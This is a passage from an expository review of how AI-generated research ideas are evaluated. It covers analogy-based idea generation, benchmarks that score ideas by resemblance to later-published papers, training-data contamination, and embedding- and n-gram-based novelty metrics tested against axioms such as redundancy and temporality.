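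Some relations matter more than others in an analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people who liken the atom to the solar system carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner argues that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction and distance together explain the orbits, while temperature plays no part. With idf weighting, BERTScore instead counts rare words more heavily, and these may name the central mechanism of an idea or just the dataset.

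In 1983, Gentner thought that counting shared features worked reasonably well for literal similarity. In *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, Gentner and Markman (1997) argued that people align structures in ordinary similarity judgments too. If that is right, the objection to counting shared features applies to ordinary comparisons as well as far-fetched analogies.

Some idea generators now search for structural matches. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had language models list the objects and relations in a research problem, find a problem in another field with similar relations, and borrow a solution from there. In one case, a model likened an implant that releases a cancer drug to a leaking underground storage tank. In both, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through an uneven medium, so the model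 proposed using software that predicts groundwater pollution.

In a human study, people judged analogy-based solutions more novel than those from a simpler cross-field search 78 per cent of the time, and considered the analogy-based solutions reasonable 67 per cent of the time. A proposal about aquifers would probably share few technical terms with a held-out paper on drug implants, even if both used the same mathematics.

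### Purpose and mechanism

Full descriptions in terms of relations are hard to extract from ordinary text. *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (Hope, Kittur and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler representation that separates a product's purpose from its mechanism, or how it works. Crowd workers marked the words relevant to each in 8,500 descriptions from Quirky, a website for product ideas. The researchers then trained a neural network to produce one vector for purpose and another for mechanism. With separate vectors, a program can search for products that do the same job in a different way, which isn't possible with a single similarity score.

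They first tested whether the vectors could find pairs of products that crowd workers had labelled as analogies. Among the top-ranked 1 per cent of pairs, 73.9 per cent were analogies when the program compared mechanisms, and 63.0 per cent when it used TF-IDF, a standard word-matching method that gives rare words more weight. These percentages fit a total of 46 pairs, with 34 analogies against 29, so the difference is small. The labels may also have favoured TF-IDF, because the workers had marked some pairs as analogies that were only superficially alike.

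A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Hope and colleagues asked 38 people to redesign existing products, such as a phone case that charges the phone. After a minute of thinking alone, each person saw 12 other products as inspiration. Five graduate students then judged the 749 resulting ideas. To count as good, an idea had to achieve the original product's purpose by a different mechanism and be feasible. These are the shares of good ideas for the nine products that came up under all three conditions:

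| Products shown as inspiration | Good according to at least two judges | Good according to at least three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Similar purpose, different mechanism | 46% | 38% |
| Random | 37% | 22% |
| Similar wording (TF-IDF) | 30% | 21% |

For the charging case, the search by wording mostly returned other phone products. The results of the search by purpose and mechanism included a suit that generates electricity from the wearer's movements. One participant then proposed a phone case powered by movement.

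Products with similar wording were no more helpful as inspirations than random ones. After adjusting for differences between participants and products, the researchers estimated that an idea had a 56 per cent chance of satisfying at least three judges if its inspirations were chosen by purpose and mechanism, compared with 16 per cent for similar wording and 14 per cent for random products. The 95 per cent interval for the first estimate is 36 to 75 per cent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

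The experiment tested what helps people have ideas, and nobody used the vectors to score the results. Also, to count as novel, a mechanism only had to differ from the original product's, even if it was common elsewhere. The network learned to predict averages of word embeddings, which don't record what acts on what, so the vectors capture much less than Gentner's relations do. Hope and colleagues accepted this loss because writing out the full structure of a complex item can take a person tens of hours.

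## Is an idea better for resembling a paper that was later published?

Suppose a program could compare purposes, mechanisms and relations as well as a careful expert, and always recognised when a generated idea was the same as a held-out paper's. A match would then show that the model had generated an idea that researchers went on to pursue, but it would leave open whether the idea was good.

### What a match and a miss are worth

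There is a reasonable case for counting a match as a success. Somebody thought the held-out paper's idea was worth months of work, and reviewers accepted the result. The test takes few resources and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Anticipating real advances is also a skill. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a good forecaster could find promising directions early and help people decide what to work on.

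The main objection is that one paper is used to represent every good idea that the same starting material could have led to. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's ideas are good, and that a good idea has a 5 per cent chance of matching the held-out paper, compared with 1 per cent for a bad one. A match raises the probability that an idea is good from 30 to 68 per cent, but a miss lowers it only to 29 per cent. Since most ideas would miss, even a program that identified every match correctly would provide almost no information about most of them.

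Averaging over many ideas helps only if good ideas from every system are equally likely to match a later paper. A system that proposes the obvious next step will probably match more often than one whose good ideas are unusual, and testing more ideas won't remove that advantage.

Published work isn't always good, either. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that acceptance, awards and citations depend on a paper's execution, writing, timing and authors as well as its idea. Xin and colleagues warn that any one signal of an idea's quality can be biased, so their benchmark combines peer reviews, later impact and experts' judgments. An idea that nobody has pursued has no reviews or citations.

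### How two benchmarks use the held-out paper

*IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2024) uses biomedical papers from 2024 that had appeared at leading conferences or, if published elsewhere, had at least 20 citations. A model reads the abstracts of a paper's references, but not the paper itself, and writes three ideas. BERTScore measures how similar these are to the paper's abstract, and GPT-4o rates the overlap of ideas from 1 to 10.

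They also wanted to measure quality, so they had GPT-4o rank the held-out idea among the three generated ones without knowing which was which. Their Insight Score is the average of this fraction over all papers:

(rank of the held-out idea − 1) ÷ number of generated ideas

If the held-out idea comes third out of four for novelty, the fraction is 2/3. A higher score means that GPT-4o preferred more of the generated ideas to the real one. These are results for four of the models when they received all the references (GPT-3.5 Turbo received as many as it could read):

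| Model | BERTScore | Novelty Insight Score | Feasibility Insight Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.620 | 0.528 | 0.207 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.619 | 0.201 | 0.305 |
| GPT-4o | 0.608 | 0.766 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.585 | 0.677 | 0.132 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the highest similarity to the held-out papers and the lowest novelty score. Across all 14 settings (seven models, each tested twice), the Spearman correlation between BERTScore and novelty is about -0.4, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. GPT-4o also ranked its own ideas as the most novel, and may have favoured them.

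Guo and colleagues accept that the same references could lead to better ideas than the held-out paper's. The Insight Score allows for this because it can rate a generated idea above the paper's, whereas no idea can get a higher similarity score than the paper's own.

*AI Idea Bench 2025* gave four idea-generating systems, all running on GPT-4o, the topic of a held-out paper and five papers that inspired it. DeepSeek V3, another language model, rated how closely each idea matched the held-out paper's motivation and experimental plan. In a multiple-choice test, DeepSeek also chose which of four papers, the held-out one or three others, was closest to each idea. A system passed if DeepSeek chose the held-out paper for either of the system's two ideas.

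In a separate competition, DeepSeek compared the systems' ideas directly on qualities such as innovativeness, importance and feasibility:

| System | Match with motivation (0–5) | Match with plan (0–5) | Competition points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist | 3.591 | 2.734 | 19,195 |
| VirSci | 2.937 | 2.123 | 23,787 |
| AI-Researcher | 2.807 | 2.024 | 29,345 |
| SciPIP | 2.437 | not tested | 11,553 |

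AI-Scientist's ideas came closest to the held-out papers, but it finished third in the competition, which AI-Researcher won easily. DeepSeek judged both the resemblance and the competition, so a change of judge can't explain the difference. The result shows that resemblance and perceived quality can rank systems differently, though not that DeepSeek's preferences were right.

### Reconstructing a known idea

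One of the benchmark's published cases shows how much the input can reveal. The held-out paper, OpenESS, presents a method for labelling objects in data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The method transfers knowledge from ordinary images and from CLIP, a model that links images with text. The input gave the topic as "open-vocabulary event-based semantic segmentation" and included the CLIP paper and two papers on labelling event-camera data. AI-Scientist proposed using contrastive training to align event data with CLIP's text embeddings.

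That is a real overlap with OpenESS, but whoever chose the five input papers had already picked out what to combine. A researcher has thousands of papers to choose from, and deciding which five belong together may be most of the idea. Another of the five papers described superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. OpenESS uses them to transfer knowledge from images, but AI-Scientist's proposal doesn't mention them.

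In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise *AI Idea Bench 2025* for emphasising the target paper, which they say is closer to reconstructing a known idea than to testing divergent thinking. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) objects that comparing an idea with a single paper penalises reasonable departures from it and doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the plan. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), by contrast, treats recovering a later paper as a legitimate thing to measure, as long as it isn't mistaken for a measure of idea quality in general.

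Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, measure how often models recover a published paper's idea, and they describe the result as recovery. They give models the paper's earlier references, with no topic or hand-picked inspirations, and ask for five hypotheses. Other models then judge whether each hypothesis matches the held-out idea. On 643 papers from six fields, the best of seven frontier models matched the idea 13.3 per cent of the time on average. When four models reviewed each other's hypotheses and chose the best by tournament, the rate rose to 36.0 per cent.

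The low rate for single models is hard to interpret as a measure of creativity, because the other 86.7 per cent of the best model's hypotheses may include bad ideas, good ideas that nobody has tried, and ideas from papers outside the test. The rate is much easier to interpret as a measure of how well a model can work out what research a particular set of references led to.

### Has the model already read the paper?

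If the held-out paper was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the paper's idea instead of generating a new one, a problem called contamination. *AI Idea Bench 2025* uses papers from after October 2023, the knowledge cutoff of the GPT-4o version it tested, and says that this eliminates the risk. Guo and colleagues similarly chose papers from 2024 because their models' training data ended before that year.

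These dates protect against overlap with training data only for the models in the original tests. *MindFlow* (2026) still uses the 3,495 papers from *AI Idea Bench 2025* and treats their ideas as "expert-written" references. *SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also tests idea generation on them. The papers were all public by April 2025, so the training data of any model trained since then may well include them.

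It is hard to check what a model remembers. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave each of five models the titles of about ten papers and asked what the papers contained. It found no obvious memorisation, but warns that this test can't detect whether a model remembers a method or a paraphrase. Li, Tang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods it might have read about with its forecasts for later ones. The success rates differed by only 0.016, but the 95 per cent interval ran from -0.053 to 0.085, and the periods also differed in how many papers they contained.

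Using only very recent papers is more convincing. On 236 papers that became public after the last of the models' knowledge cutoffs, the tournament in *Reconstruction* still reached an average match rate of 31.1 per cent. Memory of the papers therefore can't explain most of its success, although it might explain some of the drop from 36.0 per cent.

Information about the future can also leak through the input. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search restricted to old articles that returned one about the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. A held-out paper's reference list has a similar problem, because its authors chose the references knowing their idea. The safest remedy is to record the forecasts before the papers exist, which Li, Tang and colleagues propose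 but have not yet done.

### Comparing ideas with everything published later

If one paper is too narrow a reference, evaluators can use a whole field's later output. Ajith and colleagues compare each prediction with one abstract, while Li, Tang and colleagues use the broader reference. In their benchmark, which covers 52 topics and 12 dates, a model reads the literature on a topic up to a set date and writes five ideas. GPT-4.1-mini then looks for matches among papers from roughly the next four months.

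The larger target gives unusual ideas more chances to match, but also vague ones. When the models worked from a short summary of the literature, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had at least one match 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for GPT-4.1. An LLM that hadn't seen the later papers also rated Qwen's ideas as much broader. Across models, the most specific ideas matched 20.5 per cent of the time and the broadest 40.6 per cent. These results don't show how much of Qwen's lead comes from breadth.

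Recognising a match is also harder than this section has assumed. In an earlier part of the same project, people judged whether ideas matched papers. On the 30 pairs that at least two people judged, their agreement was 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had only brief instructions, so better guidance might improve agreement, but the "objective" test would still depend on someone's definition of "the same idea".

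### HindSight

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, added a measure of how influential the matching papers became. Jiang had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. The model wrote half of the ideas starting from a real paper, with access to a search of the literature from before June 2023, and the other half from only the topic's name. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025.

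The matching relies on SPECTER2, a model that produces embeddings of scientific papers. Its similarities for AI papers bunch together between 0.91 and 0.98, so Jiang set the threshold for a match at 0.96. Each later paper p has an impact score:

h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

Here c(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled from 0 to 1, and v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea's HindSight score is the highest impact score among its matches, or 0 if it has no matches.

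Ideas based on a literature search matched at least one paper 81 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for ideas generated without one. The two groups' average HindSight scores were 0.297 and 0.119, but an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, rated them almost equally overall, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. The median HindSight score for ideas based on a search was 0.403, almost exactly the score for matching a top-conference paper with hardly any citations. The score therefore seems to depend more on the matching paper's venue than on its influence.

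The most discussed result is the Spearman correlation between the HindSight score and the LLM judge's ratings:

| LLM judge's rating | Ideas with a literature search | Ideas without |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | -0.291 | -0.140 |
| Feasibility | 0.252 | 0.006 |
| Expected impact | -0.225 | -0.150 |
| Overall | -0.075 | -0.124 |

The correlation of -0.29 with novelty applies only to the 100 ideas with a literature search. None of the correlations for the other 100 is statistically significant.

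Jiang concludes that LLM judges reward ideas that merely sound novel, and the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) repeats this conclusion. Some of the examples support it. For instance, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning multi-agent systems, which matched none of the later papers and was, in Jiang's view, too broad to be publishable.

But the same correlation would appear if the judge were right. A new idea is unlike earlier work, and most published papers extend earlier work, so the idea will probably be unlike most later papers too. Jiang acknowledges that HindSight may undervalue revolutionary ideas. Li, Tang and colleagues also warn that matched ideas may only extend existing work incrementally.

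The judge's training may also play a part. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) found that an LLM critic gave rewritten versions of famous, highly cited ideas an average of only 4.78. It attributes the low scores to the critic having seen these ideas in training, and says the critic also overrated fluent combinations with no obvious precedent. Qwen3-32B appeared in 2025, so its training data could have covered many of the papers in Jiang's comparison. It might therefore have rated an idea that correctly anticipated one of them as unoriginal.

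Ratings from experts who didn't know which ideas had matches would help separate these explanations. Without them, the correlation shows that the LLM judge and HindSight disagree, but not which is wrong.

Another weakness of HindSight is that Llama may have been trained on some of the later papers its ideas were compared with. Jiang describes the six months between the study's June 2023 cutoff and the model's knowledge cutoff in December as a safety margin, but they would be one only if the model's cutoff came first. One of the study's highlighted matches, IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators with pictures, came out in August 2023, during those six months. Both sets of ideas came from the same model, so this doesn't explain the whole difference between them, but starting from a specific paper might have helped Llama recall what came next.

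The matching also relies only on embedding similarity, and SPECTER2 mainly captures topic. The literature-search group's average score was 1.1 times the other group's at a threshold of 0.93 and 3.8 times at 0.965. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well, so the size of the gap is less impressive. Scoring ordinary papers from before June 2023 in the same way would be a useful control. If they also matched, a high score would mean little more than working on a popular topic.

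### Ideation Arena

The most direct evidence on whether ideas that resemble a later paper tend to be better comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, who had human experts judge the ideas. They gave 24 systems the titles and abstracts of the references in each of 2,191 computer science papers. The systems were 14 language models and two versions each of five research agents, and none could search for other material.

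The researchers recruited 105 active computer scientists, from doctoral students to professors, and matched them to papers in their own areas. Each comparison showed two proposals for the same task without naming the systems that generated them. For overall quality, the experts chose the idea they would rather invest their own time and resources in. They also compared novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity, and could call a pair a tie or reject both proposals. From more than 6,000 comparisons, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each system. A larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated system is more likely to win a comparison.

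An appendix tests whether systems with higher ratings stayed closer to the original papers. A language model rewrote each paper as a proposal in the same format as the generated ones, and SPECTER2 measured the similarity between proposals. The generated proposals had an average similarity of 0.9346 to the original paper's idea and 0.9326 to each other, so nearly all the similarity comes from the shared topic and references. This is also a reason to distrust HindSight's matches.

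To remove this common part, the researchers subtracted each proposal's average similarity to its rivals:

margin = similarity to the original paper − average similarity to other proposals for the same task

A proposal with a similarity of 0.940 to the paper and 0.930 to its rivals has a margin of 0.010. The Spearman correlation between each system's average margin and its Elo rating was -0.041 for overall quality and -0.082 for novelty, so experts did not rate systems higher when their proposals were closer to the published idea.

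This is good evidence against using SPECTER2 similarity to a held-out paper to measure quality, but weaker evidence against treating a true match as a good sign. If the embeddings barely reflect whether two proposals share an idea, the correlation would be close to zero even if experts preferred the published ideas. The margin also depends on the rivals, since resembling them lowers a proposal's score even when they all resemble the paper.

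The test compares systems, so it can't show whether experts preferred whichever of two proposals was closer to the published paper. The published 95 per cent interval for quality, -0.281 to 0.078, is narrower than 24 systems would normally give, and presumably doesn't reflect how much the result would vary with different systems. The experts also compared generated proposals only with each other. Including the original papers' ideas in the same format, without identifying them, would show whether experts prefer the ideas researchers pursued.

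## Can distance from earlier texts measure novelty instead?

In a study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, experts who compared proposals showed no preference for the ones closest to a published paper. Perhaps difference from earlier work is a good sign instead. Several novelty measures make this assumption. A program compares an idea with a pool of earlier work and counts low similarity as novelty.

Measuring distance from earlier texts answers the main objection to judging novelty from a reference, because the score now depends on earlier work. Adding a paper that contains the idea to the pool of earlier texts can lower the idea's score. But an idea may also be unlike everything in the pool because it restates an old claim in unfamiliar words, because it makes no sense, or because the pool lacks the relevant paper.

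### Four ways to measure distance

The simplest measure looks only at wording:

novelty = n-grams of the idea that are absent from the pool ÷ all n-grams of the idea

Suppose the pool consists of two sentences from the background to Swanson's hypothesis, "dietary fish oil reduces blood viscosity" and "patients with Raynaud's syndrome have high blood viscosity". With two-word runs, three candidates score as follows:

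| Candidate | Content | Unseen runs | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| dietary fish oil may benefit patients with Raynaud's syndrome | New hypothesis | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| marine lipids make the circulation less sticky | Known fact, reworded | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| syndrome Raynaud's with patients benefit may oil fish dietary | The hypothesis backwards | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The only new claim scores lowest, because it joins familiar phrases.

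The other common measures use embeddings. Let cos(x, p) be the cosine similarity between idea x and a paper p in the pool:

mean distance = 1 − average of cos(x, p) over the pool

nearest-neighbour distance = 1 − highest cos(x, p) in the pool

Neither formula allows for how crowded a field is. A distance of 0.20 may be large among papers that all resemble each other and small among papers that don't. Relative neighbourhood density adjusts for this. Let d(x) be the average distance from x to its k nearest papers. The program computes the same average for each of those papers and ranks the idea among them:

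score = 100 × share of the k neighbours p for which d(p) < d(x)

If an idea's average distance to its five nearest papers is 0.20, and those papers' own averages are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.25, the idea is more isolated than four of the five and scores 80. In a sparser field, where the papers' averages are 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.30, an idea with the same average distance would be more isolated than only one of them and score 20.

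### One copied paper in a large pool

Mean distance and nearest-neighbour distance can disagree completely about a copied idea. Take a pool of 100 papers. Idea X copies one of them exactly and has a cosine similarity of 0.40 with each of the other 99. Idea Y copies nothing, but it belongs to a busy part of the field, so its average similarity is a little higher:

| | Idea X (a copy) | Idea Y (not a copy) |
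|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean cosine | 0.406 | 0.450 |
| Mean distance | 0.594 | 0.550 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.40 |

Mean distance rates X, the copy, as the more novel idea. The paper it copies raises X's mean similarity to the pool by only 0.006, and in a pool of 1,000 papers the increase would be 0.0006. Mean distance mostly measures how unusual an idea's subject is within the pool.

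*MindFlow*, a 2026 system that chooses a different sequence of thinking steps for each topic, computes novelty as mean distance. It calculates the distance separately for an idea's motivation and its method, then averages the two. Six experts also ranked the ideas of four systems on 50 topics. AI Scientist came last on novelty by a clear margin in both the computed scores and the experts' rankings, so mean distance can detect large differences between systems. The order of the other three systems differed. On the novelty of methods, the experts ranked VirSci above MindFlow, but MindFlow had the highest computed score and VirSci the third highest.

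Wang and colleagues mix the two distances in LigBench. Their program retrieves related papers and calculates

s = 0.6 × highest cosine + 0.4 × mean cosine

similarity-based novelty = 5 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−12 × (s − 0.72))))

The second formula turns similarity into a score from 0 to 5, with 2.5 at s = 0.72. If the program retrieved all 100 papers in the example, the copy would score 1.88 and the other idea 4.48. That is the right order, although 1.88 is generous for an exact copy. (Retrieving only the closest papers would raise the mean similarity and lower the copy's score.)

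In the LigBench tests, the final novelty score, which combines the distance mixture with an LLM's estimate, had a correlation of 0.724 with human judgments. The correlation was 0.612 with only the mean distance in place of the mixture, and 0.621 with only the distance to the nearest paper. The LLM's estimate alone had a correlation of 0.651, so adding just one of the distances to it seems to have made the score worse. The 0.724 is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the weights that gave the highest correlation and don't report how many judges or ideas the figure is based on.

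### Unusual wording in fiction

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether n-gram novelty is associated with creativity in literary text. They took 50 passages from *New Yorker* stories and had OLMo and OLMo-2, two language models with public training data, write 50 more on the same content. Professional writers read the passages closely and judged whether each selected expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

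In their ICLR 2026 paper, Saakyan and colleagues reported 7,542 annotations by 26 writers. In the longer version of the paper, the total is 8,618, including a small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

Their measure of n-gram novelty is subtler than a share of unseen runs. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the models' training data, and calculates how often the word follows that run there. It then combines these probabilities into a perplexity:

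perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Two words with probabilities of 0.5 each give a perplexity of 2. If the second word's probability is 0.02, the perplexity is 10. Rare continuations therefore raise perplexity even when every pair of words has occurred before.

N-gram novelty was positively associated with judged creativity. Each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative (odds ratio 1.96). But in about 91 per cent of judgments on expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, the writer judged the expression not creative.

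That percentage should be compared with the baseline for all the preselected expressions. The writers marked only about 7 per cent of them as novel, so at least 93 per cent of those judgments were also negative. High n-gram novelty therefore raises the chance that an expression is creative only slightly, from a very low level. Filtering for high n-gram novelty would also discard good material, since a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for its foreshadowing, which depends on the surrounding story rather than on rare words.

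The effect also depended on who or what wrote the text. In human writing, n-gram novelty had no detectable effect on whether an expression made sense in context. In OLMo-2's writing, each standard-deviation increase in novelty reduced the odds of making sense by about 38 per cent, and in OLMo's by about 16 per cent. A measure that is harmless for comparing human authors may therefore give higher scores to a model's mistakes.

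These findings concern fiction, where an original phrase can be an achievement in itself. A research idea can be original even when it is worded plainly, so the link between unusual wording and originality is probably weaker for research ideas, though the study didn't test this.

One remedy is to require quality as well. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* scores a text by the harmonic mean of its share of unseen n-grams, u, and a quality score, q:

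novelty = 2 × u × q ÷ (u + q)

A text with u = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Gibberish therefore scores low, but the fact about marine lipids still scores high, because it is correct, clearly written and composed entirely of unseen word pairs.

### Three requirements for any novelty score

Researchers can test a novelty measure without knowing how novel any paper really is. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, score the same paper twice, change the pool in between, and check that the score moves in the right direction. They propose three axioms:

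- **Redundancy:** the score must fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
- **Relevance:** the score must rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- **Temporality:** the score must fall as the pool moves later in time.

A measure must satisfy the axioms to measure novelty properly, though it could satisfy them all and still be poor.

Liu and Zhai sampled 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. Each paper had a pool of earlier papers from the same area, usually more than a thousand. To test redundancy, they added either an exact copy of the paper or a thorough paraphrase by GPT-5-mini to the pool. For a harder test, a model split the paper's abstract into about seven claims and reworded them, and the researchers added each claim to a different abstract in the pool. Some versions of this test used only a quarter of the claims.

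The relevance test replaced the whole pool with papers from a distant field. One test of temporality compared the most recent papers published before the paper in question with an equal number published after it. The later papers should contain some of the paper's contribution and so make the paper look less novel.

The table shows how often each system's score moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure, so a system that often gives the same score twice can do worse than the 0.50 expected from random movement:

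| System | Method | Exact copy | Paraphrase | Quarter of claims, scattered | Distant field | Later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | Nearest-neighbour distance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| RND | Relative neighbourhood density | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| SemNovel | Distances on a two-dimensional map of embeddings | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| FastTextLOF | How isolated a title's embedding is | 0.52 | 0.50 | – | 0.65 | 0.50 |
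| NovaScore | Separate claims checked against the pool | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| AI Scientist check | LLM verdict after a literature search | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| RAG-Novelty | LLM rating with information about similar papers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ARC | Shared keywords and similar titles | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The AI Scientist check was expensive, so Liu and Zhai ran it on only three of the ten areas.

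Nearest-neighbour distance did best overall. It found nearly every copy and paraphrase, which is a real advantage over matching words. ARC, the lexical check in a system called AutoResearchClaw, also found every exact copy but only 60 per cent of paraphrases. Its formula is

novelty = 1 − highest value of (0.7 × keyword overlap + 0.3 × title similarity)

where keyword overlap is the number of shared keywords divided by the number of different keywords in the two texts together. It ignores papers whose combined similarity is below 0.25. Adding one reworded claim to another paper's abstract hardly affects that sum, and ARC's score stayed exactly the same in 98 per cent of these tests.

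Some poor results are due more to the test than to the method. SemNovel creates a new map for every pool, so distances on different maps aren't comparable. When Liu and Zhai kept the map fixed, SemNovel's pass rate for a distant field rose to at least 99 per cent. FastTextLOF uses only titles, so it couldn't be tested with planted claims.

RAG-Novelty's failures are harder to justify. It receives the average similarity and average date of the papers it retrieves, but not their text. In more than half of the tests, its rating didn't change, even when the pool contained an exact copy.

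### Scattered claims

Nearest-neighbour distance isn't designed to detect when a paper's claims already exist across several earlier papers, none of which resembles the paper as a whole. When Liu and Zhai spread all of a paper's claims across several papers in the pool, its average distance fell from 0.230 to 0.206. When they put the same claims into a single pool paper, it fell further, to 0.187. Relative neighbourhood density changed more when the claims were spread out, because several moderately close papers affect a local average more than one very close paper does.

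NovaScore extracts individual claims from a paper, retrieves similar ones from the pool and checks whether any of them entails the paper's claim, so its score doesn't depend on where the planted claims are. The average fell from 0.642 to 0.593 when they were scattered and to 0.594 when they were together. The low pass rate in the table partly reflects ties. With a quarter of the claims planted, the score moved the right way for 43 per cent of papers, the wrong way for 25 per cent and not at all for the rest. The signal is weak, but stronger than the pass rate of 0.43 makes it look.

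NovaScore missed more than a quarter of exact copies, although comparing embeddings, which takes far less compute, finds almost all of them. A program that checks claims separately can also miss the contribution of a paper that combines known claims into a new argument.

OpenNovelty compares a paper's contributions with candidate papers and writes an assessment that cites its evidence. Since it gives no single score, Liu and Zhai checked whether it named the planted papers as precedents. On 100 papers from two areas, it identified all the exact copies, 96 to 100 per cent of the paraphrases and 76 to 78 per cent of the scattered claims, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they are the best evidence in the benchmark that a program can recognise old content spread across several papers. OpenNovelty uses about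 half a million tokens per paper, so running it on thousands of generated ideas would be expensive.

The tenth system is a tournament in which an LLM repeatedly chooses the better of two proposals. When the researchers added a copy of a paper to the tournament, the paper's rank often fell, but it fell about as often when they added an unrelated paper. The LLM has to judge which proposal a conference accepted, so it has no particular reason to penalise duplication.

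### Time and real precedents

Swanson's hypothesis was new in 1985 and familiar in 1987, so a distance measure should in principle score it as less novel once the pool includes the later papers. In practice, the measures barely did so. Liu and Zhai divided each pool into four periods with equal numbers of papers. Nearest-neighbour distance put the oldest two periods in the right order 73 per cent of the time, but the newest two only 60 per cent of the time. No system reliably gave a paper a lower score against later work than against the newest earlier work.

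Embeddings seem to reflect the language of a period as well as its ideas. A paper looks more distant from texts written long before it and from texts written after it, even if those later texts build on it. The later papers in each test came from a short period after the original (median length 232 days), so many of them may have been written too soon to reflect its contribution. But restricting the test to cases where a later paper cited the original did not improve the results.

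Planted copies are also easier to find than real precedents. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer for ICLR had disputed a submission's novelty by naming an earlier paper. They scored each submission with and without that paper in the pool:

| System | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 50 | 147 | 0 |
| Relative neighbourhood density | 67 | 126 | 4 |
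| NovaScore | 47 | 103 | 47 |

Nearest-neighbour distance can change only if the named precedent becomes the closest paper in the pool, and the precedent was typically the eighth closest. An average over the nearest 20 papers would have changed for more than half of the precedents, though perhaps only slightly. NovaScore moved in the wrong direction as often as in the right one, so its changes here look like noise.

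Reviewers can be wrong about precedents. An LLM audited 50 of the cases and judged that 86 per cent contained a genuine dispute and the correct earlier paper, but it didn't establish whether the reviewer was right. Even so, a measure that can't reflect the paper a reviewer had in mind is of limited use for checking that reviewer's objection.

### Reviewers' novelty ratings

Comparing a measure with reviewers' novelty ratings seems the obvious alternative to artificial tests. ICLR reviewers gave such ratings in 2022 and 2023. Liu and Zhai took the 100 papers rated highest for technical novelty and the 100 rated lowest, keeping only papers on which the reviewers agreed. They did the same for empirical novelty.

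Seven of the eight scoring systems had correlations with the technical ratings between -0.12 and 0.18. The exception was RAG-Novelty, at 0.69, although it usually fails to detect an exact copy. To find out why its correlation was so high, the researchers gave RAG-Novelty the literature information for a different, randomly chosen paper. The correlation hardly changed, at 0.68. The LLM must have based its ratings on the title and abstract, and they probably reflected general quality.

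The reviewers' ratings had the same problem. ICLR accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical novelty and one of the 100 with low novelty, so anything that predicts acceptance will appear to predict novelty.

Liu and Zhai also report that RAG-Novelty's correlation vanished among accepted papers. This is much weaker evidence than the test with the swapped literature, because the accepted group for technical novelty contained those 88 highly rated papers and only one low-rated paper. Even a perfect measure would have had little variation to explain.

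As validation, Wang and colleagues report that accepted NeurIPS papers had a higher average LigBench novelty score than rejected ones, 2.627 compared with 2.234. The difference could come from novelty, quality or both. Agreement between LLM judges and experts about ideas also doesn't show that either group is judging novelty alone.

### When the source is hard to find

In the planted tests, the copied text is always in the pool. A system checking a generated idea against the whole literature has to find the source first, and how hard that is depends on how the idea differs from the source.

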